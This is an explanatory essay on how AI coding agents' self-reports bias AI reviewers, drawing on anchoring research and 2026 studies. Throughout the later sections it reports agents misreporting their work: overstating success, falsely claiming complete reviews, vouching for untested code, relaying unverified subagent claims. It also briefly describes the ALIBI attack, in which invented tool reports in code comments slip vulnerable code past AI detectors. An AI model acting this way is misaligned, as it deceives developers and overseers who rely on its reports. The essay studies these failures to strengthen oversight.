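# Narrative anchoring in AI review: how an implementer's account of its own work affects the reviewer

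## Self-reports and how they reach an AI reviewer

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, editing files and running commands. When it stops, it usually writes a short account of what it did, and a second model often reads that account before checking the work. Narrative anchoring is a bias that moves the second model's verdict towards the account by more than the account's reliability justifies. Most of the evidence concerns software, where agents write changes and other models review them.

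For example, a web shop might list a customer's orders twenty to a page, with a bug that repeats the last order on each page at the top of the next. The shop's developer asks an agent to fix this. The agent corrects the starting position of each page, and the repeats disappear. It also rewrites the line that calculates the number of pages, which now divides the number of orders by twenty and rounds down. A customer with 40 orders correctly gets two pages, but a customer with 45 also gets two, so the last five orders never appear. This is an off-by-one error, a count that is one too high or too low. The project's tests all use a customer with 40 orders, so they pass, and the agent reports, "Fixed, all tests pass." A second model then receives the change and is asked to approve it or send it back.

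The true statement "All tests pass" makes the false statement "Fixed" easier to believe. The case is invented, but the fault is ordinary. *cross-agent-review*, a small experiment on hiding an implementer's confidence from reviewers, includes an off-by-one error at a pagination boundary among its five planted bugs.

The implementer is the agent that did the work, and the reviewer is the model that checks it. The implementer's written account is the self-report. Some of a self-report only describes the work, such as which file the agent edited. The part that judges the work ("fixed", "all tests pass", "I am confident in this") is the self-assessment. Developers increasingly hand over a task and come back to a report, and an agent that resumes the work in a later session depends on records of what happened earlier. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful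 Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report often becomes the main account of the work for both. They annotated 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

### What a reviewer may receive

A reviewer usually sees the self-report and the code together in a pull request, which is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse. It contains the edited lines, a title, a description and the commit messages, which are short notes that accompany each saved step. The implementer's opinion of its own work can appear in several of these parts.

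| What the reviewer may receive | In the pagination case | Does it carry the implementer's judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Orders repeat from one page to the next, please fix" | No, provided the reviewer gets the developer's own wording |
| Change | The edited lines of the paging function | No, comments aside |
| Code comments | "Covers the last page too", above the faulty line | Often, and they travel inside the change |
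| Commit messages | "Fix pagination bug" | Usually, mixed with a statement of intent |
| Test output | A log in which every test passes | Not in a complete log, though the implementer may have picked the tests and the lines to show |
| Self-report, often reused as the pull request's description | "Fixed, all tests pass" | Yes |
| Whole transcript | Every command, result and remark from the agent's session | Yes, many times over, beside raw results that could contradict it |

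Commit messages are hard to classify because they usually combine the implementer's intent with its assessment of its own work. "Fix pagination bug" contains both the purpose of the change, which the reviewer needs to know, and a claim that the change succeeds. Implementers could in principle separate the two easily, but they seldom do.

Review products routinely pass much of this material to the model. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that PR-Agent places the contributor's title, branch name and description in its prompt next to the code, and that CodeRabbit adds titles, descriptions and commit messages to its review context. *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that GitHub Copilot focuses on the changed lines but also takes in titles, descriptions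 and commit messages. There is a good reason to include this text, because hiding it would make it harder for a reviewer to interpret changes whose purpose is not clear from the code.

Some reviewers also fetch material themselves. Mitropoulos and colleagues describe Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a reviewing role where it searches the project's files, reads the project's history and looks things up on the web. They reproduce a configuration from the open-source project xbmc that starts a review when someone opens a pull request. The model's instructions are to look for bugs, security holes and performance problems, post a comment if it finds any, and approve if everything looks good.

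For a reviewer of that kind, deleting the self-report from the prompt achieves little. The reviewer can still read the commit message in the project's history with one command, and the comment above the faulty line is part of the code. A blinded review therefore has to withhold the self-report and every other text that repeats it. Starting the reviewer afresh is a weaker measure. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a page of course material, describes a verifier that runs in a fresh context window, without the earlier conversation, so that its verdict "is not colored by the assumptions that produced the code". This removes the transcript, but the verifier may still read a confident commit message or a handover note in which the first agent says that the bug is gone.

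A review process can also give the reviewer the transcript on purpose. Yang and colleagues cite Agent-as-a-Judge, an evaluation method in which a model inspects an agent's files and its record of actions to decide whether the agent met the task's requirements. Such a judge gets the best evidence available, including the test log, but also every optimistic remark the implementer made. In the pagination case, the judge could see from the log that no test used a partly filled last page, but it might not check.

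### How common AI review of AI work has become

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 and found 2.83 million pull requests written by AI agents. At least one AI reviewer had examined 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. Nearly all of these reviews are recent. Between the first and third quarters of 2025, the quarterly count of agent-written pull requests reviewed by a different AI product rose from 57 to 25,492, and the count reviewed by the same product rose from 40 to 57,080.

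Copilot reviewed 166,442 of its own pull requests, about two thirds of all the AI-reviewed ones, so the total reflects how one product works more than it reflects a general habit among developers. But other companies' products did almost all the AI reviewing of pull requests from Claude Code and Cursor.

The absolute counts are lower bounds, because Selvanayagam and Ghaleb recognised agents by text signatures or vendor-controlled accounts and missed any agent with neither. The 8.8% figure is less reliable, because missing signatures affect both the number of reviews and the number of pull requests it is divided by. The data also exclude private repositories and any human review done alongside the AI review. A verifier that runs inside the implementer's own session, before anyone opens a pull request, would leave no review event on GitHub either. Anthropic's course material uses this arrangement,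 in which the reviewer can easily get the self-report directly from the implementer.

Reviews also start quickly. Where both timestamps were usable, the median wait for the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the author and reviewer were different products and 4.7 minutes when they were the same. After a minute or two, few people will have commented, and the implementer's description is probably the only account of the change. The GitHub data cannot show whether that description sways the reviewer, because they include no independent record of which changes were faulty.

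### Anchoring and its neighbours

The idea of anchoring comes from the psychology of human judgement. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. The participants first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for groups that started from 10 and 45% for groups that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people begin at the starting value and adjust too little.

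People can also anchor on a starting value they produce themselves. In the same article, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512, presumably because both groups multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there. The correct answer is 40,320. A reviewer might similarly anchor on its own first impression, for example after reading the correct half of the pagination change, and hiding the self-report would not prevent that.

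A self-report such as "Fixed, all tests pass" carries information, because implementers are right some of the time, so a sensible reviewer should give it some weight. Narrative anchoring is only the weight given beyond what the evidence justifies. This makes it harder to demonstrate than the textbook anchoring effect. A number on a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so any influence it has on an estimate is an error, but a verdict that changes after a self-report does not by itself prove a bias.

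A prosecutor's sentencing recommendation is a closer parallel to a self-report than the wheel is, because it is both relevant to the case and partisan. *The debiasing paradox*, a study of judicial decisions in China and the United States, summarises earlier findings that such recommendations shift experienced judges' sentences towards them even when the judges consciously dismiss them as one side's position. Dice rolls also shifted judges' sentences, but a meta-analysis of 45 legal experiments found larger effects from relevant anchors than from irrelevant ones. If models behave similarly, which is an open question, a plausible self-report should influence an AI reviewer more than a random number would.

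Several other biases can produce the same wrong approval:

- Framing is a shift in judgement when the same problem comes in different words, as Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, showed for human choices; in review, it is the difference between asking a model to confirm that the paging code meets the standard and asking it to find what is wrong.
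- Deference to authority is a shift that depends on who stands behind the work, such as a principal security engineer instead of a junior developer, with the code unchanged.
- Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the stated belief of its user at the expense of accuracy, so it needs a developer who says "I think this is done", where anchoring needs only the implementer's text.
- Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour output that is its own or resembles its own, and it could operate on the paging code with no report in sight.

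Confirmation bias is the hardest to distinguish from anchoring. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, a paper on doctors' reasoning, places anchoring at the first weighing of information, when an early cue sets a reference point for what follows without fundamentally changing how the doctor searches for evidence. A reviewer with confirmation bias would go further and look mainly for signs that the paging code works. The distinction is sound, but an experiment that records only verdicts cannot detect it, because either bias can lead a reviewer to approve the code despite the missing last page.

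### The names under which the evidence appears

"Narrative anchoring" is not an established term in the research literature, so a search for it will miss nearly all the relevant work. The search will instead find the similar phrase "narrative anchor", which has unrelated meanings. *LitVISTA* (2026), a benchmark on literary text, uses it for a word that stands for an event in a story, and *Context Is Not Comprehension* (2025) uses it as an evocative label for the result of a calculation hidden inside a story.

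The relevant research uses other terms, which don't make clear what text the researchers varied. Mitropoulos and colleagues write of "confirmation bias", and in their controlled experiment they changed a statement in the review prompt about whether the code contained a vulnerability. Shahriar and colleagues use "cognitive heuristics" to cover three separate manipulations, which changed the supposed author of the code, the wording of the task and the verdict of an earlier analysis. They call only the last of these anchoring, and they call the first the halo effect.

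Outside code, Duricic and Lacic (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, attached earlier scores and revision details to texts before a model rated them. "LLM-as-a-judge" is the usual term for a language model used as a grader, and a useful search term. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) uses "score anchors" for scores supplied to models that assess research, and one of its measures is how often the model copies the supplied score as its final score. Germani and Spitale (2025) use the term "source framing" in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, in which models judged 4,800 short statements on social and political topics.

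These manipulations differ from an implementer's account of its own work because they come from someone else. An earlier score comes from a previous judge, and a prompt line calling the code bug-free comes from whoever requests the review. The closest match is *cross-agent-review*, which calls its subject "framing" and its remedy "redaction". It compares packages without the implementer's self-assessment against packages that state the implementer's confidence at one of three strengths. The mildest version is little more than "Tests pass."

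## How a self-report can change a review

The reviewer in the pagination case could catch the fault, because the line that rounds down is part of the change and a test with 45 orders would expose it. If the reviewer reads "Fixed, all tests pass" and approves the change, the approval doesn't show whether the reviewer skipped the line or read it and accepted it. A report could cause this mistake in at least five ways. They leave different signs in a review, and researchers have evidence for only some of the five.

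### Five routes to a wrong approval

The report can direct where the reviewer looks. If the agent adds that the bug was in the starting position of each page, the reviewer may go straight to that line, find it correct and pay little attention to the page count. An experimenter could detect this by recording which lines the reviewer opens or quotes, and by planting known defects both inside and outside the part of the change that the report describes. If the report is steering the reviewer, the reviewer will miss more defects outside that part than inside it, and the location of the missed defects should change when the experimenter rewrites the report to describe a different function. This effect is still conjecture. Shahriar and colleagues gave each model a single function in one prompt, without tools, so there was no search to record.

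A report can also suggest what kind of fault to look for, which can help. If the agent mentions that it changed how the site counts pages, a good reviewer will think to check a partly filled last page. If a report has this effect, reviewers should catch more faults of the kind it suggests, and the same number or fewer of other kinds. The closest evidence is about the wording of the review request rather than a self-report. When Shahriar and colleagues asked models to identify violations of secure coding guidelines, the models caught more vulnerable functions than they did with a neutral request, but they also flagged more functions that were sound.

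A model can flag more vulnerable code without understanding it better. In the same study, GPT-5.2 passed nine vulnerable functions when the prompt named no author or named a junior developer, but flagged all nine when the prompt credited a principal security engineer. It identified the real vulnerability in only two of them, was partly right about two more, and was clearly wrong about the other five. In one case, the code would crash on duplicate names, but the model reported a memory error that did not exist. Because a rejection alone could be luck, an experimenter has to check that the reviewer identified the planted defect.

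A reviewer can rely on a stated result instead of running a check. "All tests pass" is true in the pagination case, so running the same tests again would only confirm it. The statement does harm if the reviewer takes it as proof that the code works and never tries a customer with 45 orders. The reviewer's command log would then show fewer test runs and fewer new tests when the report states a result than when it doesn't. An experimenter could also supply a report that claims the tests pass when they fail, and see whether the reviewer repeats the claim without running them.

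The evidence supports only part of this route. Shahriar and colleagues found that a note about an earlier security check changed most models' verdicts, and that in five of the eight models an explicit "SAFE" was more reassuring than a statement that the code had passed its checks. The models could not run anything, so the study could not show whether such a note leads a reviewer to skip running checks. Results for claims inside the code itself are mixed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how AI auditors treat the output of code scanners, describes an attack called ALIBI, which gets vulnerable code past AI detectors with comments that include invented tool reports. It also cites a 100-sample benchmark in which adversarial comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

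*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a false claim of checking. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, with customer reviews as evidence. Some recommendations broke one criterion, such as price, and came with a statement that the assistant had re-examined that criterion and confirmed it was met. The experimenters wrote these statements from a template, but they otherwise closely resemble self-reports. The models still caught nearly every error. However, the prompt always included a customer review that contradicted the false claim, whereas in the pagination case nobody has run the test that would contradict the report.

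The self-report can also make the reviewer less willing to call something a defect. The reviewer may read the faulty line and see that rounding down could lose a page, but assume that code with passing tests must handle this somewhere else. It then either leaves the problem out of its review or mentions it as a minor suggestion and approves the code. If this were happening, reviews with and without the self-report would contain the same remark but differ in its severity or in the verdict.

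This route has the best evidence. Shahriar and colleagues found that detections and false alarms rose and fell together, as they would if the reviewer's threshold for flagging a problem had shifted. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested cues such as authority and hints that code was a refined version, and also found that AI judges readily changed their decisions about identical code. An effect on severity is conjecture, because neither Shahriar and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues asked for a severity rating. A self-report can also make a reviewer stricter. In the restaurant experiment, more detailed accounts of careful checking made three of the five models more likely to reject correct recommendations.

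Finally, a report can make the reviewer stop sooner. A reviewer with tools must decide when to stop checking, and one passing test run that agrees with the report may seem sufficient. The log would then show fewer commands and an earlier verdict, and detection should recover if the experimenter makes the reviewer continue for a fixed number of steps. This is also conjecture, and common experimental designs prevent the effect from appearing. Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had models check solutions to math problems and switched off their extended reasoning in the main study so that every condition had the same budget.

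### How much a report should count

Bayes' rule shows how much weight a reviewer should give a report. It updates the probability of a claim according to how often a piece of evidence appears when the claim is true and when it is false. As an illustration, suppose that 30% of changes are defective, and that a confident report accompanies 70% of the defective changes and 95% of the sound ones.

Out of 1,000 changes, 300 are defective and 210 of those come with a confident report. The other 700 are sound, and 665 of those come with one. The chance of a defect, given a confident report, is therefore

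210 / (210 + 665) = 0.24.

The report should lower the reviewer's estimate from 30% to 24%. The drop is small because implementers in the example are nearly as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. The lack of a confident report should change the estimate much more, raising it to 72%, because 90 of the 125 changes without one are defective.

A reviewer that acts as if the chance of a defect were 10%, rather than 24%, is anchored. Its estimate would be right only if confident reports accompanied about a quarter of defective changes, but they accompany 70%. This error can change what the reviewer does. Suppose an extra test takes one unit of effort and would certainly find any defect, while a missed defect creates six units of work. The test is worth running whenever the chance of a defect is above one in six, or about 17%, so the anchored reviewer would skip a test it should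 run.

How much weight the reviewer should give a self-report also depends on what else it knows. If it has run the tests itself, a report that all tests pass adds nothing. If it has tried 45 orders and seen five disappear, it should not believe any report that the bug is gone. The benchmark also requires real figures for how often confident reports accompany defective work, and these differ between agents and tasks.

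Shahriar and colleagues argue for two reasons that the changes they measured were bias rather than a sensible use of context. First, an alarming cue might justify a closer look, but a closer look at sound code should find nothing wrong. False alarms nevertheless rose almost as much as detections. Second, reassuring cues do not remove a vulnerability, but they led models to pass code that the same models had flagged when the cues were absent.

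These arguments show convincingly that the cues did not make the models inspect code better, but they do not quite establish bias. A reviewer that can't tell good code from bad with certainty should flag fewer changes when it learns that defects are rarer than it thought. It will then raise fewer false alarms but also miss more real faults. Some shift of this kind is correct, and it is bias only if the reviewer shifts too far.

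### Threshold shift and lost discrimination

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, can answer that question. In this theory, each change gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Defective changes give more evidence on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, so a sound change that looks odd can seem worse than a defective one that is neatly written. The reviewer calls a change defective when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

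An experimenter observes two rates. The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of defective changes that the reviewer reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes that it calls defective. Two formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language models deciding when to act, convert these rates into separate measures of ability and willingness to flag:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

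c = −(z(hits) + z(false alarms)) / 2

Here z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(30%) is −0.52. The first measure, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average sound change and the average defective one, in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The second measure, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. Again with illustrative numbers:

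| Review | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| With report: threshold shift | 65% | 17% | 1.34 | 0.28 |
| With report: lost discrimination | 65% | 30% | 0.91 | 0.07 |

Detection falls by the same amount in both reviews with a self-report. In the threshold shift, false alarms also fall and d' hardly changes, so the reviewer distinguishes defects from correct work about as well as before but flags less readily. In the other case, the reviewer misses more defects without raising fewer false alarms. Instructing it to flag more readily could undo the threshold shift but would not restore lost discrimination.

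Overall accuracy can rise even when a reviewer misses more defects. If 30% of changes are defective, the blinded reviewer gives the right verdict on 73% of all changes. The reviewer with the shifted threshold gives the right verdict on 78%, although it misses 35% of the defects instead of 20%. Its accuracy is higher because most changes are sound and it wrongly flags fewer of them. A more lenient threshold can also be a real improvement if the reviewer was flagging too much. Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 false alarms from one of their models by hand and found that 82% were simply wrong, so greater leniency helped in that case.

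The sign of c is easy to misread. Researchers call a high c "conservative" because the reviewer is reluctant to report a defect. In code review, such a reviewer is lenient, but a cautious engineer would probably use "conservative" to mean strict.

The Bayesian example also gives the correct size of the shift. A confident report multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. In the standard form of the theory, this raises the best threshold by −ln(0.74)/d', which is 0.22 for the blinded reviewer above. That reviewer's detection rate would fall from 80% to about 73%, and its false alarm rate from 30% to about 23%. The reviewer in the table moved its threshold twice as far, as if the chance of a defect had fallen to 19% instead of 24%. A reviewer that treated the chance as 10% would detect only about 44% of defects, with 7% false alarms. This calculation assumes that the costs of errors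 stay the same and the report is equally informative about changes that look suspicious and changes that look fine.

The two measures correspond only roughly to the five routes. A higher bar for calling something a defect raises c. Looking in the wrong place, skipping a test or stopping early should lower d', because the reviewer has less evidence. But these can also look like a threshold shift if the reviewer approves whatever it has not examined. Suppose the report leads it to approve one change in five unread, and it reviews the rest as before. Its detection rate falls to 64% and its false-alarm rate to 24%, so d' drops to 1.06 and c rises to 0.17. An experimenter would need the log of what the reviewer did to find the cause.

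A finding that d' did not change also needs care. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found a change in c, but no detectable change in d', after giving models a completed check and repair of a different problem. In their design, the standard error for a change in d' was exactly twice that for a change in c, so a loss of discrimination had to be twice as large as a threshold shift to be detected. The simple formula for d' also assumes that evidence from sound and defective changes is equally spread out. If the spreads differ, the formula can show a change in d' when only the threshold has shifted. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for unequal spreads. The assumption is easier to test if the reviewer rates its confidence in each verdict, because each confidence level then acts as a separate threshold.

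### Why models defer to a stated conclusion

Language models sometimes accept a conclusion that comes with no argument, and the way an answer is presented also affects whether they accept it. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each one a conflicting answer from another model. When the other answer arrived as a user's follow-up message, with its full reasoning, the models adopted it 56.1% of the time on average. When the models judged both answers side by side, they chose the other answer 43.6% of the time. The rate was higher with the follow-up message for seven of the eight models and lower for GPT-4o-mini.

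Reasoning made a rebuttal more persuasive, even when the reasoning was wrong. A formal message that gave only the other answer succeeded 24.1% of the time, while one that included part of the reasoning succeeded 43.3% of the time. But the most persuasive message gave no reasoning and only asserted that the answer "should be" the other option. Models adopted that answer 84.5% of the time, and gave up correct answers in 75.7% of cases. The two messages without reasoning are not fully comparable, because the formal one also asked the model to consider its earlier analysis.

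"Fixed" is a similarly bare assertion, so it is plausible that reviewers defer to it. But a reviewer usually hasn't committed to an answer before reading the report, and the report comes from another agent rather than an objecting user. Some of the yielding was also reasonable. Kim and Khashabi found that models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. In a sample of 319 cases, another model rated the successful rebuttals as slightly better reasoned, on average, than the answers they replaced.

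Anchoring can be measured in the probabilities a model gives to possible answers before it produces one. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that numerical anchors generally shifted these probabilities in six open models, although the size of the effect differed greatly between models. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) examined them while GPT-4.1 graded a piece of creative writing from 0 to 5. With no information about earlier attempts, the model gave a 93% probability to a score beginning with 5. With an earlier score and revision details in the prompt, it gave nearly all the probability to a score beginning with 4. Changing the earlier score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference.

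If self-reports work in the same way, a modest "Tests pass" could influence a reviewer as much as a boast. An experiment that compared only mild and strong reports would then find no difference and miss the effect. However, the pattern does not always hold. On a summarisation task, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 points for every extra point in the earlier score, and two of the three Llama models that Kapetanovic and colleagues probed showed little or no effect. Anchoring was also weakest for code review in their main experiment.

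Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced anchoring through the internal connections of four small models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They put an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine, containing a number, before factual questions and compared the results with those for a matching sentence without a number. In all four models, the number strengthened the answer closest to it relative to the correct one. Mostly the same connections carried the effect for low and high numbers. But the most important connections differed between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which had been trained further to follow requests. Later training may therefore change how a model anchors, and results from one version may not hold for the next. Because the study used small models and irrelevant numbers, it is weak evidence about how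 a large reviewer model handles a relevant claim.

Chen and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why a longer account can instead make a reviewer more suspicious. A longer account contains more claims to confirm, and the models in their study often treated a claim they could not confirm as false. When the customer reviews did not name the restaurant, about 60% of the models' stated reasons for wrongly rejecting a recommendation mentioned the missing name. Adding the names eliminated that complaint, but more detailed accounts still led three models to reject correct recommendations more often. Stated reasons are not always the real ones, but a long list of checks in a self-report could plausibly have the same effect on a reviewer that cannot run them.

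A reviewer is probably easier to anchor when it is uncertain. Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and remained susceptible when they were not, whether or not they were right. Shahriar and colleagues found something similar in code. Stating an earlier result changed detection by an average of 16.8 percentage points for vulnerabilities that require following values or program state, and by 10.5 points for those with a recognisable surface pattern. They suggest that the harder cases lie closer to the models' decision boundary.

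Part of that gap may come from measuring detection in percentage points. Across four of the models, the neutral detection rate was about 79% for the harder vulnerabilities and 91% for the easier ones. Raising c by 0.3 would lower 79% to 69% but 91% only to 85%, so the same threshold shift looks larger on the harder cases. Those cases would still lose more detections in practice. The pagination fault is probably one of the harder cases, because the faulty line looks normal until the reviewer works through what happens to a customer with 45 orders.

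## How often agents' reports are wrong

Approving a change because an agent reports that it fixed the bug does harm only when the report is false. The error rate of reports therefore helps determine whether reviewers' tendency to follow them needs correcting, and how much weight a report deserves, as in the Bayesian example above. Three studies from 2026 found that coding agents made false reports at rates from about 15% to 80%. The rates differ largely because the studies counted different things.

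### Reports from everyday development

Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They took one report from each session that had a suitable one and kept 435 after excluding reports that were out of scope or impossible to classify. One author compared the claims in each report with the commands, outputs and messages that came before it, and a second verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what they established, but not just because a test was lacking.

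By this standard, 162 of the reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two had exactly one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. Most individual claims were still accurate. Yang and colleagues also tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims, and the detector's published precision and recall imply that about a fifth of those claims were unfaithful.

The paper presents 37.24% as a description of its sample, and the figure may not hold elsewhere. SWE-chat covers public projects whose developers chose to log their sessions, so it over-represents early adopters and leaves out companies' private code. Reports with claims that couldn't be settled from the records also stayed in the total, which lowers the figure.

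To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, Yang and colleagues turned to a separate collection, in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 of these claims into four categories:

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent raised a service's limit to 20,000 results and told the user to refresh to see them all, but the page still requested 100 |
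| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent announced "All clean" on the basis of an output line that showed only that a check had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent said a fix was already in a pull request that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

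A claim can fall into more than one category. The percentages cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Users soon notice when a feature that an agent called finished does not work, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody catches.

In one case of overstated success, an agent had to update an existing pull request. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But it had pushed the branch to the main repository, while the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project. The user noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts. In a related group of 71 claims, the agent promised behaviour under a condition that its code did not handle. The pagination report from the first section would belong to this group.

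After a user challenged a claim, resolving it took an average of another 4.3 user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.57 minutes.

A report can contain a false claim even when the work it describes is sound. An agent that had created four to-do files reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. All four files were there, and only the count was wrong. An agent can also describe faulty code accurately, for example by listing the tests that passed. The 37.24% figure therefore measures how often a report contains a false or unsupported statement, and the share of defective changes could be higher or lower.

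### Claims of a complete review

Some claims are easier to check than "Fixed" because they can be compared with a log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents tell the truth about how much they have read. They built five tasks in which an agent had to review 100 to 519 documents and write a one-page brief, such as a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. Each task contained one to four planted defects. Eight proprietary models worked in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models worked in Claude Code, for 1,140 runs in total. The researchers prompted the agents to say how they had scoped the review and put no pressure on them to claim success.

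The test for whether an agent had read a file was lenient. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and saved brief with the list of unread files.

The agents touched every file in 366 runs, or 32.1%. In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review. In another 213 it did not mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues call the first two outcomes misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of incomplete runs. By model, this share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

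The ranking of the models depends on whether a report counts as wrong when it omits that the work is incomplete. Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of explicit false claims, at 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but it failed to mention the gap in another 65.9%.

These rates are calculated only from runs known to be incomplete. Someone reading an agent's report doesn't know whether the run was complete and sees only the claim to have reviewed everything. In this experiment, at most 366 such claims were true and 409 were false, so a claim of a complete review was wrong at least 53% of the time.

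Agents also missed more of the planted defects in runs where they explicitly but falsely claimed full coverage (58.2%) than in runs where they touched every file (32.4%). The miss rate was highest, at 76.8%, in runs where the agent admitted it had not covered every file, but a reader of those reviews would at least have been warned.

Even agents that touched every file missed about a third of the defects. Some never saw the faulty line, because a file counted as touched if the agent had seen just one line of it. Others may have seen the faulty line without recognizing the error. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model only the file with a defective proof, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that it had checked the argument line by line.

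A further experiment with six models compared runs in which the agent had to delegate work to subagents (helper agents it starts itself) with runs in which it could not. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, and misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. Among the incomplete reviews, however, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, so an agent that left a review incomplete was even less likely to say so.

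Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are for large reviews and should not be applied to ordinary bug fixes.

### Completion claims checked against the record

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agents could test their work on a small set of visible cases, and the researchers then tested the result on hidden ones. For two of the three task types, the researchers also audited the coding agents' 61 final reports, comparing each with the commands the agent had run, the files it had delivered and the feedback it had received.

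In 40 of the 61 reports, the agent said the work was complete, and the record contradicted nine of these reports (22.5%). In the other 21, the agent acknowledged partial completion or failure, and the record contradicted none. If the nine contradictions had been distributed at random among the 61 reports, the chance of all nine being in the first group would have been about 1.6%, so the difference is unlikely to be luck. With only 21 reports in the second group, however, its true error rate could still be as high as about 13%. Part of the difference may be that an agent that admits failure makes fewer claims that an auditor could contradict.

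Six of the nine contradicted reports were about newly built agents. In four of those six, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program produced the required output on both visible cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

The audit defined false reports narrowly, so a report about the visible cases did not count as false just because the work failed on the hidden ones. Such failures were common. The 50 attempts to build an agent from nothing averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases. Eleven of them had reached at least 90 on the visible cases by the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A coding agent could therefore truthfully report excellent test results and still deliver something that hardly worked.

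### What developers disclose

Developers publish some evidence of their own in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the cards for its Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". An implementer can therefore describe its own actions accurately and still pass on a subagent's false claim. A reviewer could not tell from the final report which statements the implementer had checked.

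Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. That finding concerns answers in general, but it is a reason to doubt that the model is certain when its self-report sounds confident.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding work. In its summary, OpenAI instead emphasises that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the highest rate in the card's chart of misaligned behaviour at about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. This is far below the rates in the three studies, but it is not specific to completion claims, and misaligned behaviour is probably a much narrower category than any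 unsupported statement in a report.

Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI responded to false claims from its earlier model o3 by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for honestly admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models they tested came out after that training, and the models' reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

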